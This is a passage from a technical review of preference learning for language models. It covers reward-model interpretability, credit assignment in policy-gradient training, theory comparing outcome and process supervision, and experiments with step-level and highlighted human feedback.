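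Step 4 also separates common but weak tendencies from rare but strong ones. On Chatbot Arena, the principle of choosing an overly lengthy response applied to 97% of comparisons and was right in 57% of them. On AlpacaEval, the principle of choosing a numbered list applied to only 12% of comparisons but was right in 73% of them.

Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, taking each method's ten strongest features per dataset. Of their own 50 features, 43 significantly predicted raters' choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles from Inverse Constitutional AI. The principles tended to be broader, and none captured the preference for unsafe answers on LMArena. Movva and colleagues developed one of the methods they were comparing, but they also found that each method picked up some things the other missed.

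### Reward models that show their sums

Both methods describe a dataset from the outside. The reward model that a developer trains on the same data may rely on other features. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, put the sparse features inside the reward model, so that the score is a weighted sum of them:

reward = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

where z₁ is how strongly the first feature is active. Training needs only ordinary comparisons of whole responses. GPT-4o then describes the features by looking at texts that activate them. One feature with a positive weight responds to calculations and programming, and another to ethical considerations such as privacy.

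A developer who dislikes what the model rewards can change a feature's weight directly, without affecting the scores of responses in which that feature is inactive. When Zhang and colleagues changed the weights of safety-related features, the scores of the targeted responses changed substantially, while other scores changed very little. *SparseRM* (2025) describes a related reward model, in which four of the ten most important features for judging truthfulness concerned whether a statement is correct.

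Such a model calculates its score using exactly this weighted sum, which is an advantage over a regression fitted afterwards. But the version with 8 billion parameters can use up to 192 active features for one response, and the short description of each is only approximate. The sum also doesn't explain why the raters made their choices. For example, the model may have learned to reward calculations because correct answers in its training data often contained them.

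### Asking people to correct or explain the inference

A rater can sometimes say whether an inference about their preferences is right. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) built a system that writes its inferences as sentences people can edit. To prepare the system for films, for example, they had a language model list reasons to choose one film over another and condense them into ten dimensions, such as emotional depth and humour. The model then compared films on each dimension, and the researchers found the direction in the films' embeddings that best matched each set of comparisons.

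In two experiments, 450 people made 20 choices each about moral dilemmas, and 449 others did the same for films. Using the ten dimensions instead of ten random directions improved predictions of choices held back for testing by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. However, random directions are a weak baseline. A standard statistical method that picks the ten directions along which the options vary most did about as well as the ten dimensions for films and somewhat worse for dilemmas.

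After each choice, some participants saw three inferences about what they liked. One group could confirm or remove each inference, and another could change it on a five-level scale from "skip" to "love". The system used their answers as a starting estimate, which it then adjusted to fit their choices.

| Type of edit | Gain in accuracy, dilemmas | Gain in accuracy, films |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (could be chance) |
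| Change the level | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

People who confirmed or removed statements about films clearly preferred the resulting summary of their tastes, although it predicted their choices no better. So a person's approval of an explanation is weak evidence that it is accurate. The researchers also derived 15 dimensions for AI responses, such as conciseness and depth, but did not test them on people. These dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between responses, compared with about 15% for films, so the film results may not carry over to AI responses.

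Another option is to ask people for their reasons when they choose. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, using imaginary mushrooms that varied in six features, including colour, smell and weight. If someone prefers one mushroom to another and mentions only its colour, the method treats weight as irrelevant to that comparison. It then adds a comparison in which the two mushrooms swap weights and the verdict stays the same.

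In simulations and in a study with 36 people, this method produced accurate reward models from fewer comparisons. It helped most when only one of the six features mattered. Describing the important features didn't take significantly longer than only making comparisons, but stating a preference on every feature did, though each group had only 12 people. The participants had been told how to value the mushrooms, so the study shows only that people can report reasons they have been given, not that they know their own.

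A cheaper approach is to have an AI model guess the reasons for each verdict. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to label the likely reasons in five areas, such as style and harmlessness. They used these labels to keep the mix of preferred features steady over repeated rounds of training, because the mix otherwise drifted towards the most popular features. The method picks one label in every area, even areas that had nothing to do with the verdict.

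### How feature weights can mislead

Features that tend to occur together are hard to separate. When LMSYS controlled only for formatting, lists had a coefficient of 0.111. Adding length to the regression reduced this to 0.031, because answers with lists also tend to be longer. The coefficient for length barely changed, from 0.267 without the formatting features to 0.249 with them. The data had enough long answers without lists, and short answers with lists, to separate the two effects.

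A missing feature can distort a weight even more. In the Community Alignment comparisons that involved sustainability, Movva and colleagues found that the topic was often irrelevant to the request. Someone asking for elegant outfits for a formal event, for instance, got a recommendation to rent or buy second-hand. The result for sustainability may therefore not mean that raters didn't care about the environment, especially as 75% of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

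Suppose that 100 comparisons each include one answer that mentions sustainability. In 80 of them the topic is irrelevant, and that answer wins only 8 times. In the other 20 it is relevant, and the answer wins 14 times. Overall, these answers win 22 times out of 100, so a regression without a feature for relevance would estimate a strong dislike of the topic. A reward model that learned this pattern could penalise an answer about sustainability even when the user had asked for one.

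A feature can also predict choices without having influenced them. If raters choose accurate answers that happen to sound confident, "prefers confidence" will predict their verdicts well. Findeis and colleagues warn that several lists of principles can fit the same data equally well. A feature that did not influence raters may still matter to a developer, because a reward model can learn to reward it. The experiment with reversed verdicts on LMArena is good evidence about what reward models learn from the data, whatever the users' motives were.

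Like the averages in conjoint analysis, these weights can hide opposite tastes. Most raters in Community Alignment preferred lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. They could let the weight vary by rater because the dataset records who made each choice. Differences between datasets can be just as large. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF, so a developer who mixes these datasets may find that jokes have almost no effect overall.

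Findeis and colleagues examined two groups of PRISM raters from different parts of the world who had unusual opinions of particular models. The principles suggested that one group liked concise answers, while the other often wanted more detail. These explanations are tentative because they came from only 30 and 80 comparisons, and the researchers had no separate data to test them on.

### Changing one feature at a time

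Researchers can test whether a feature affects raters' choices with a controlled rewrite, which changes only that feature of a response. Raters can compare the two versions directly, which shows whether they like the change. Or researchers can show each rater one version, chosen at random, next to a competing response, which measures how much the change affects how often raters choose the response. As in conjoint analysis, random assignment separates the feature's effect from the effects of everything that normally accompanies it.

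Formatting is the easiest feature to isolate, since a program can remove headings and bold text without changing the wording. But cutting an answer in half usually removes information, and making it sound more confident can change what it claims. Peng and colleagues say their method of swapping irrelevant features may be difficult to apply to text, for example if the feature is toxicity. Hosking and colleagues, in their experiment with cautious and assertive answers, had models write whole answers in each style, so the content could differ as well as the tone.

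Rewriting can also improve or damage an answer by accident. A researcher can check for this by having an AI model write a third version that paraphrases the original without changing the feature. If the original wins 50% of its comparisons, the paraphrase 51% and a more confident version 56%, the best estimate of the effect of confidence is 5 points, not 6. Detecting a 5-point effect reliably takes about 1,600 comparisons for each version, so it makes sense to use regressions to find promising features and save rewrites for those that matter most.

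Such an experiment can show whether a particular group of raters favours more confident answers to a particular type of question. It can't recover the reason for an individual verdict in an old dataset, because the rater saw only the original pair. It also can't determine whether the reward should include a preference. If users choose confident answers even when the facts are identical, the developer still has to decide whether to train the model to sound more confident.

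## How does training divide one score among the parts of a response?

In its simplest form, training doesn't divide the score at all. It applies the whole score to every word.

A language model writes a response one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. A *policy-gradient* method changes the model's parameters in the direction

A × (∇ log p₁ + ∇ log p₂ + … + ∇ log p_T)

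where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token, and ∇ log p₁ is the direction of change that increases log p₁ fastest. A is the *advantage*, the amount by which the response scored better than a baseline. If A is positive, the update favours every token in the response, and if A is negative, it works against every token. Because the same A multiplies every term, the method cannot separate useful steps from spurious ones, as Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, point out. Working out which parts of a response earned or lost the reward is the problem of *credit assignment*.

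One popular method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several responses to the same prompt. It calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the response's score and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose four answers to the person with the symptoms score 2, 2, 0 and 0. The average and the standard deviation are both 1, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1.

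One of the two better answers is kind but gives the wrong dose. If the model was equally likely to write the right or wrong dose at that point, this answer's update, with a step size of 0.2, makes the wrong dose e^0.2 ≈ 1.22 times as likely as the right one. This raises the wrong dose's probability from 50% to 55%. The right dose would have gained just as much if it had appeared in this answer instead.

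*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) describes a model that wrote a database query that was correct except for the column it selected. Training combined several automatic rewards, and credit from some outweighed the penalty for the error, so the update reinforced the whole query, including the wrong column.

If all four answers had scored the same, the scores would have given GRPO no training signal, however much the parts of the answers differed. Equal scores are common on hard problems. Agrawal and colleagues found that a model with 1.5 billion parameters earned no reward on 45.6% of the prompts in a mathematics dataset.

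Some methods give tokens different advantages. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that InstructGPT used, trains a second network to predict the final score from an unfinished response, and uses these predictions as a separate baseline for each token. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment, Zhang (2026) notes that researchers still debate how good these baselines are. Zhang calls a shared advantage a crude approximation, but one that works for shorter responses.

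### Why the errors can average out

The approximation works because the wrong dose also appears in answers that score badly, and those answers make it less likely. Suppose a response has *m* parts, each of which is independently good (+1) or bad (−1) with equal probability, and the score R is their sum. If x₁ is the value of the first part, the push towards making that part good is proportional to

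x₁R = x₁(x₁ + x₂ + … + x_m) = 1 + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x_m

Each of the last *m* − 1 terms is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so it averages zero and has a variance of 1. The average push is therefore 1, the same as if the rater had scored the first part alone, but the other parts add a variance of *m* − 1.

With nine parts, this noise has a standard deviation of √8 ≈ 2.8, almost three times the size of the signal. A response whose first part is bad still has a positive total 36% of the time. Averaging over 800 responses reduces the standard error to 0.1. With 101 parts, the same precision requires 10,000 responses. Bundling requires many responses in this model, but the number grows only in proportion to the number of other parts.

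If the rater gives only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, based on whether the total of the nine parts is positive, the average push on the first part falls to 0.27. The noise shrinks proportionally less, so the developer needs about 55% more responses than with the total itself to get the same precision relative to the signal.

### When parts always appear together

Averaging fails if the parts don't vary separately. Suppose the model always gives the wrong dose after a warm opening and the right dose after a curt one. The rater adds 2 points for warmth and 1 point for the right dose. Warm answers score 2 and curt ones score 1, so training makes the model warmer and the wrong dose more common. A warm answer with the right dose would score 3, but the model never writes one, so feedback on its answers can't reveal this. This is the aliasing problem described earlier, except that the model being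 trained produces the bundles.

A little variation in the dose lets the model learn, but slowly. If a warm answer gives the right dose with probability *p*, the average push towards the right dose is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). This product is 0.25 when both doses are equally likely and 0.0099 when only one warm answer in a hundred gives the right dose, so learning is about 25 times slower at first in the second case.

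Hidden information can make it impossible to tell even whether a choice helped or hurt. Zhang proves this with an abstract example, which can be pictured as an AI agent that opens files with tool A or tool B. The agent always uses A for the first of two equally common file types and B for the second. It always succeeds, and the log doesn't record the file type. The same log would result from two opposite situations. A might work on every file and B only on the second type, in which case choosing A over B raises the chance of success from 50% to 100%. Or B might work on every file and A only on the first type, in which case choosing A lowers it from 100% to 50%.

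A developer could settle the question by restoring the same situation and trying the other tool. Restarting an ordinary text response from a chosen point is easier, but something then has to judge the new version.

### Redistributing the score

Many recent methods try to divide a whole-response score more sensibly among tokens. *ARCA* (2026) describes a common form, in which each token gets a nonnegative weight, the weights sum to one, and each token's term in the update is multiplied by the advantage and its weight. A weight of 1/*T* for each of *T* tokens treats them all alike.

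This kind of redistribution can change the size of the update to each token's probability, but not its direction. If the response has a positive advantage, the wrong dose can get a small weight, but training on that response can't make the wrong dose less likely.

The weights can come from the reward model itself. In *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) calculate how the reward model's score would respond to small changes in the model's choice at each position. They then check whether GRPO's planned update at that position would raise or lower the score. They give larger weights to positions where the update looks most useful, keeping each update between a quarter and four times its usual size. In the example above, the probability of the wrong dose would still rise from 50% to at least 51%.

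In one training response, the model corrected "Greek Empire" to "Ancient Greece", and the method gave a very high weight to the word "accurately" in the correction. In a low-scoring response, the method concentrated the penalty on "Google", which the model had named without enough clues.

Hu and colleagues compared several methods on Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters. The table shows how often the trained model's answers beat reference answers on AlpacaEval, a test with open-ended instructions.

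| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Same push for every token (GRPO) | 37.4% |
| Direction-aware weights | 49.6% |
| The same weights, shuffled among the tokens | 32.6% |
| Changes in the reward model's score as the response grows (RED) | 13.2% |

The shuffled weights were just as unequal as the originals but did worse than equal weights, so the gain depended on matching the weights to the right tokens. The method increased computing time by 5.7% to 9.1%. The benefit was much smaller for a version of the model that already followed instructions well, where the method's win rate was 73.7% and GRPO's was 72.8%. That difference is smaller than the variation between training runs.

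RED, the method that did worst, scores the response after each new token and credits the token with the change. If the score is 1.0 before a sentence and 2.5 after it, the sentence gets a total credit of 1.5. This method can give a bad sentence negative credit, which positive weights can't do. But a reward model learns from finished responses, so its scores for fragments may be unreliable.

A more principled version credits each segment with the change it makes to the *expected* final score. If a half-finished solution has a 40% chance of success before a step and a 70% chance after it, the step earns 0.3. This idea comes from the RUDDER algorithm, which *RREDCoT* (2026) adapts to written reasoning. Estimating each chance with a standard error of five percentage points takes about 100 sampled continuations, so a response with 20 segments would need about 2,000. *RREDCoT* notes that sampling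 for every segment can make online training too slow, while using fewer segments makes the credit coarser.

Researchers also disagree about how finely to divide the score. In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that raters judge claims and sentences, and that a single token often has no meaning of its own. If the overall score is noisy, dividing it among hundreds of tokens can amplify the noise. Their method replaces each sentence with alternatives to measure how the reward model's score changes, then divides the score among the sentences. A small network divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

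In experiments with a nine-billion-parameter model, dividing the score only among tokens was more likely to make early training unstable than dividing it only among sentences, especially with large step sizes. But the token-only version came closer to the full method in final results. An AI judge preferred the full method to the token-only version by about 49% to 42%, and to the sentence-only version by 54.5% to 35.4%. Stable training and good final answers may require dividing the score at different levels of detail.

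Direction-aware weighting, RED and the sentence-based method all use a reward model to divide credit among the parts of a response, so the reward model's mistakes affect how the credit is divided. If the reward model learned to reward warm openings because they accompanied accurate answers, redistribution will send more credit to the openings. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* avoids part of this problem by starting with several separate rewards. It runs the query through the model with and without the information used to check each reward, and sends that reward mainly to the tokens whose predicted probabilities change most. Because the rewards for format and column choice stay separate, the query can gain credit for its format while the wrong column is penalised.

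### When totals are enough

A model gets feedback only on its finished responses under *outcome supervision*, and on each step under *process supervision*. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, process supervision only modestly reduces the amount of data needed.

They consider a fixed dataset of responses, each with *H* steps and a total score. Each step consists of a situation and an action taken in it, and the true total is the sum of the scores for the steps. The learner starts with a set of candidate scoring rules, one of which is correct, and proceeds as follows:

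1. Split the dataset in half.
2. For every response in the first half, use each candidate rule to score the steps, and add up the scores. Choose the rule with the smallest sum of squared differences between these totals and the real ones. This is a *least-squares* fit.
3. Use the chosen rule to fill in the missing step scores in the second half.
4. Give the completed data to any learning algorithm that requires step scores.

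Jia and colleagues then bound the error in the chosen rule's prediction of a new policy's average total. With high probability,

error ≲ H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

where *n* is the number of responses, |R| is the number of candidate rules, δ is the accepted probability of failure, and ≲ means that the bound omits a constant factor. C measures *coverage*, or how well the old data represent what the new policy will do.

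To halve the error, the learner needs four times as much data. Doubling the number of steps in the responses, with nothing else changed, raises the bound eightfold. The bound grows polynomially (as a fixed power of the length) rather than exponentially. Some problems require an amount of data proportional to C even with step scores, so outcome supervision is statistically no harder than step-level supervision in the worst case, up to polynomial factors in *H*.

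The result extends to comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model, but with a weaker error bound. If total scores range from 0 to V, the bound has an extra factor of V × e^(2V), because the logistic curve flattens when scores are far apart.

### What coverage means

C is the largest ratio of how often the new policy produces a given combination of situation and action to how often the old policy did. If the new policy gives the right dose in 60% of responses and the old one did so in 3%, that action alone makes C at least 20. If the old policy never gave the right dose, C is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing.

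Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which missing data leave the best choice unknown. Every response begins with the same kind of step and ends with option A or option B. The learner is considering two scoring rules:

| | First step | Option A | Option B | Total with A | Total with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rule | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
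| Rival rule | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

If the data contain only responses with option B, both rules fit perfectly, and the learner can't tell that A is better.

Surprisingly, C in the theorem can refer to single steps instead of whole responses. Suppose a response involves 20 independent choices between two options. The old policy chose at random, and the new policy always picks the first option. Each choice is twice as likely as before, but the whole sequence is 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely. Earlier analyses often depended on the ratio for the whole sequence.

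A scoring rule can predict total scores accurately while giving some steps the wrong individual scores, for example by giving an early step 5 points too many and a later step 5 points too few. Jia and colleagues prove that such errors are limited if different beginnings can lead to the same situation and what happens next depends only on that situation. If the rule overrated one beginning but not another, the same set of endings could not correct the totals for both, and some totals would be wrong. Only a constant shift can go undetected, such as 0.20 points too many for every beginning and 0.20 too few for every ending, and it doesn't affect comparisons between policies.

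This argument is less useful for language models. If every token is a step, the situation includes all the text written so far, and two different beginnings never lead to the same situation. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of single steps then essentially reduces to coverage of whole responses. The comparison with process supervision still holds in theory, but the bound can grow exponentially with response length and become too weak to be useful in practice. A better bound would require treating many different texts as the same situation, for example when they make the same claims in different words.

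### When the signal fades

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, is much more pessimistic about long chains of reasoning. In his model, the outcome is pass or fail and depends only on where the chain ends up. An early mistake affects the outcome only through the steps that follow, and each of those steps can make a good start harder to tell from a bad one.

Suppose a solution is either on track or off track after an early step, and each later step has a 5% chance of switching it to the other state. After 20 more steps, the chance of being on track is 56% for a solution that started on track and 44% for one that started off track. After 50 steps, the chances are 50.3% and 49.7%, so the final answer provides almost no information about the early step.

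Emadi measures how different two distributions are with a quantity called χ²-divergence. If a good and a bad version of step *t* initially differ by Δ², and each later step preserves at most a fraction η of the difference, the divergence between the outcomes is at most η^(H−t) × Δ². To tell the two versions apart with a total error rate of ε, the learner then needs at least

n ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^(H−t) × Δ²)

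outcomes. The table shows what this means for Δ² = 0.1 and ε = 0.1.

| Steps remaining | η = 0.9 | η = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67 | 10,000 |
| 50 | 1,600 | 450 million |
| 100 | 300,000 | 25 quadrillion |

For language models, Emadi links η to how randomly the model picks its words, since more varied continuations make it harder to trace an outcome back to an early step. Sampling many continuations from the same point helps only up to a limit. If the correlation between their outcomes is 0.1, any number of them is worth at most ten independent ones. Checking intermediate steps restarts the decay, but long chains of steps need many checks.

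### When the useful clues cancel

The theorem of Jia and colleagues applies to existing data. Chen, Jia and colleagues prove that totals can also be enough in *online* learning, where the model chooses which responses to try next. Their algorithm needs an amount of data proportional to C_cov × H³/ε², apart from factors for the complexity of the candidate rules. Here ε is now the acceptable shortfall from the best policy, and C_cov describes the coverage that the best possible fixed dataset could provide.

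However, in the example with options A and B, an algorithm that first fits a scoring rule and then plans with it may settle on the rival rule and keep choosing B. Choosing B produces no evidence against that rule, so the algorithm never finds that A is better. The algorithm of Chen, Jia and colleagues evaluates scoring rules and plans together and favours optimistic combinations that fit the data, which makes it more likely to try A.

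They also construct a problem with only two steps in which totals are exponentially worse than step scores. It resembles a guessing game. The learner guesses a hidden direction in a space with *d* dimensions, and the first step's score rises as the guess gets closer. The second step's score falls by the same amount, so the clues cancel in the total unless the guess is correct. With their formulas, the scores look like this:

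| Closeness of the guess | First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.78 | 0 | 0.78 |

A learner given the step scores can work towards the answer in roughly d²/ε² attempts, but with only the totals it has to search through a number of guesses that grows exponentially with *d*.

Exact cancellation is artificial, but raters' judgments could come close to it. If every extra detail in an answer earns points for thoroughness and loses the same number for length, the total doesn't change, even though both judgments are informative.

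### Why these results are compatible

Coverage is very poor in the guessing game because each guess leads to a different situation, and no dataset of reasonable size can cover them all. A learner with step scores can still succeed, because the scores follow a simple pattern that it can extend to guesses it hasn't tried. The total hides this pattern. The positive results don't guarantee success with little data here, since C_cov is exponential in *d*.

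Emadi gives a similar reason why the theorem of Jia and colleagues doesn't help with long reasoning chains. In his setting, coverage worsens exponentially with length. The two results also measure success differently. Jia and colleagues want to predict a policy's average total, while Emadi wants to know whether a particular step was good. In the example with 50 remaining steps, the early mistake is almost impossible to detect because it changes the chance of success by only about half a percentage point. Ignoring it does little harm to a developer who cares only about the final answer, but it could do much more harm to someone who reads the reasoning and relies on the early claim.

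The amount of data needed also depends on how a mistake affects the score. If a rater adds up the parts, a wrong dose in the first paragraph lowers the score by the same amount whether five or fifty sentences follow it. The other parts add noise but don't weaken the signal, so the required data grow in proportion to *m* − 1. The signal decays exponentially when the score depends only on the final state and later steps can repair or spoil what came before. Ratings of advice or explanations seem closer to the additive case, and automatic checks of a final mathematical answer are closer to Emadi's model. Even in that model, the signal doesn't decay if each state leads with certainty to a different successor, because then η = 1.

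### What the theorems assume about raters

The least-squares method assumes the total score is the sum of the parts' scores. Suppose a rater gives 1 point if the diagnosis and the dose are both right, and 0 otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common, the best-fitting additive rule starts at −0.25 and adds 0.5 for each correct part. An answer with only the right diagnosis then scores 0.25, although the rater would give it 0.

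A scoring rule can avoid this mistake by making the dose's score depend on the preceding diagnosis. In principle, the last step's score could depend on all the preceding text, which would let the rule reproduce any consistent verdict. But each distinct text would then count as a separate situation, and coverage would get exponentially worse as responses get longer. The theorem gives useful guarantees only if raters' judgment of each step depends on just a limited summary of what came before.

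People may also base their judgments on things that no step contains, such as what they expect to happen next. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, cite evidence that people comparing short segments of behaviour consider how good the final position is as well as what happened along the way. For example, they would probably prefer a robot that is approaching its goal to one that is moving away, even if both are the same distance from it on average. Adding up what each segment contains would miss this, so Assmus and colleagues' model of preferences includes the rater's forecast of what will happen next.

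*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies other conditions in a related setting, where an AI model writes out its thoughts about a solution before predicting whether the solution succeeds. Training on the outcome alone forces those thoughts to contain information about individual steps if the predictions become accurate and the outcome depends closely on which steps are correct. The guarantee weakens if the model can predict the outcome from a shortcut. By analogy, if length or a confident tone is enough to predict raters' judgments, a reward model can predict them without learning which claims are true.

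The theorems also assume that raters apply the same standard throughout. Suppose raters become one point stricter during a project, just as a new version of the model starts adding citations to every answer. The citations add half a point, but the average score still falls by half a point, so the least-squares fit gives citations a value of −0.5. More ratings from the same two periods would only make the developer more confident in the wrong value. To separate the two changes, the developer could have raters score some of the old answers again.

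## Do separate ratings of the parts train better models?

In several experiments, models improved more when trained on separate ratings of the parts than on ratings of whole responses. But the advantage was often small, and in many of the experiments something else also differed, such as the starting model or the kind of reward model.

### Two experiments from 2023

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) ran one of the first direct tests. Crowdworkers marked three types of error in a small language model's answers to questions about supplied passages: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; false or unverifiable facts; and missing information. The researchers trained a reward model for each type and called the method Fine-Grained RLHF. The first model scored each part of a sentence, the second scored each sentence,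 and the third scored the whole answer for completeness.

For comparison, the same workers looked at four answers to each question and said which one in each pair was better. Both tasks took about six minutes per question and paid $1.65. With about 2,800 questions, each method used roughly 280 hours of labelling, so the test was fair in terms of time, although the error marking covered only one answer per question instead of four.

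The policy trained on separate labels made fewer errors of fact and relevance than the ordinary RLHF policy. Its answers were more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with the rest tied. This test favoured the new policy because the evaluators looked for the same faults it was trained to avoid. When they judged overall quality, they preferred the new policy in 30.5% of cases and the ordinary one in 24.5%. If those figures cover the 200 questions in the main evaluation, the new policy won 61 to 49, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

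The reward models differed more clearly. The one for completeness predicted the workers' judgments correctly 70.9% of the time, compared with only 57.2% for the one trained on overall preference. The workers also agreed with each other more on each type of error than on which answer was better. Narrow questions seem to have been easier for people to answer and for a model to learn.

In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues tested whether showing the policy where a fault is helps. An existing classifier rated the toxicity of text from 0 to 1. One policy received a single reward based on the score of its whole output. Another received a reward after each sentence, equal to the drop in toxicity since the previous sentence. The RED method similarly credits each token with the change in a reward model's score.

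These sentence rewards add up to the same total as the single reward, apart from a constant. But they reduced the toxicity score from 0.192 to 0.081, while the single reward reduced it only to 0.130. Both policies used the same classifier, so the benefit came from showing where the toxicity was.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI studied step-level labels for mathematics in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Human labellers read solutions by a version of GPT-4 and marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first error. The dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The researchers used it to train a *process reward model*, which estimates the probability that each step is correct. They multiplied these probabilities to score a solution, so three steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 would score about 0.41.

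The researchers used these scores to choose among a policy's solutions, not to train the policy. For each problem, the policy generated many solutions, the reward model picked one, and the researchers checked that solution's final answer. This procedure solved 78.2% of 500 test problems and 72.9% of questions from recent science and mathematics exams. On the exams, a reward model trained only on whether final answers were correct reached 63.8%, and choosing the most common answer reached 61.3%.

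The outcome reward model learned from about ten times as much data as the other reward model, with labels from an automatic check of the final answer. The other model's labels came from people. The researchers mostly showed them wrong solutions that looked convincing, because they expected to learn more from those.

Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which only the labels differed. To avoid paying for more human labelling, they used their large process reward model to label the solutions. Step labels produced better reward models than whole-solution labels at every dataset size they tried. This is unusually clean evidence that the step labels themselves helped, although they came from a model that imitated human labellers.

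The two kinds of human label might also take similar effort in this setting. Without an answer key, a labeler has to find a mistake to know that a solution is wrong, so pointing to the first one adds little work. Outcome labels take much less effort when a program can check the final answer.

### Step labels since 2023

Researchers now have several ways to label steps without people. In *Monte Carlo estimation*, a common method, a model finishes the solution several times from a given step. In a typical version, the step counts as correct if at least one of these attempts reaches the right answer. This can label a wrong step as correct if a capable model recovers from the mistake, or a correct step as wrong if a weak model fails after it.

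Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared human labels with labels from two automatic sources. They trained a reward model on each source and gave it two tasks. The first was to find the earliest error in a solution or confirm that there was none, scored by an F1 that combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions. The second was to choose one of eight solutions, and the choice counted as a success if its final answer was right.

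| Source of step labels | Training examples | Finding errors (F1) | Choosing a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| AI judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Monte Carlo estimation | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The reward model trained on human labels was clearly the best at finding errors, even with the fewest examples. It was slightly worse than the other two at choosing a solution, and none of the three beat taking the most common answer, which was right 66.2% of the time.

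One reason is that the policy sometimes reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. A reward model that detects the fault will reject the solution, but the second test counts it as correct. Another is that the human labels were for solutions by OpenAI's model, while the test used solutions by one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Step labels can therefore train a model to check reasoning without making it better at picking correct answers.

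People now have a smaller role in this work. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes human labels as a source of benchmarks and of starting material for automatic methods. *SCAN* (2025) still found a significant gap in effectiveness between automatic and human labels. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) reports that its labelling method, which needs neither people nor repeated attempts to finish a solution, beats Monte Carlo labels at judging steps. *PRO-Step* (2026) uses an AI model to label the steps when training models that search for documents before answering. The researchers checked a sample of 50 search-and-answer sequences by hand and agreed with 84% of the step labels.

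### Marking passages and rewriting them

Most writing doesn't divide into steps that are right or wrong. CH-Wang and colleagues had raters highlight passages they liked or disliked, and found a way to train on these highlights without first building a reward model for each type of fault.

They gave the marks and the raters' reasons to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that had written the responses. The model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right, producing a complete new version of the response after each change. The researchers treated each version as better than the one before it and trained on these pairs with methods similar to DPO.

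Suppose a rater dislikes the wrong deadline and a rambling paragraph in the answer about the tenant's deposit. The first rewrite corrects the deadline and the second shortens the paragraph, which gives two training pairs. The answers in each pair differ mainly in one respect, so the policy can learn about the deadline separately from the paragraph.

The researchers produced 1,303 such pairs from 277 responses, then compared seven models, including the original. Four people made 263 comparisons between the models' answers to 40 new prompts. The researchers converted these judgments to *Elo* ratings, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval for each model's difference from the best one.

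| Training data | Pairs | Elo | Difference from best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 1383 | −305 to −71 |
| Finished rewrites, as examples to imitate | – | 1377 | −310 to −70 |
| Ordinary comparisons | 277 | 1465 | −247 to −4 |
| Original and first edit | 277 | 1525 | −183 to +52 |
| Original and finished rewrite | 277 | 1612 | −155 to +52 |
| Sample of stepwise edits | 277 | 1620 | −120 to +105 |
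| All stepwise edits | 1,303 | 1634 | – |

The best model's lead of 169 points over ordinary comparisons means that it should win about 73% of the time. The interval runs from 51% to 81%, so the human verdicts support the direction of the result better than its size. An AI judge made many more comparisons and found a larger gap, with ratings of 1629 and 1376 and a much narrower interval.

### Did the labels or the rewrites help?

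Extra labelling time cannot explain much of this gain, since highlighting added only 9% to the 419 seconds a comparison took. In an hour, a rater could make 8.6 ordinary comparisons or highlight 7.9 pairs of responses. Each highlighted pair yields about 9.4 stepwise edits, so an hour of highlighting produces about 74 training pairs.

The larger number of training pairs isn't the main reason either, since the model's rating with only 277 stepwise edits was 1620, almost the same as with all 1,303. Training on the original response and the finished rewrite worked about as well, so it may not matter much whether the model sees each change separately.

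This leaves the human labels and the rewriting as possible causes. Raters comparing two responses can only choose between answers the model has already written, whereas rewriting creates a new answer that may be better than both. An AI model can also criticise and rewrite its own work, and might find many of the same faults without human help. CH-Wang and colleagues had not yet tested this, so their experiment shows that highlighting and rewriting together can beat comparisons, but not how much the highlighting contributed.

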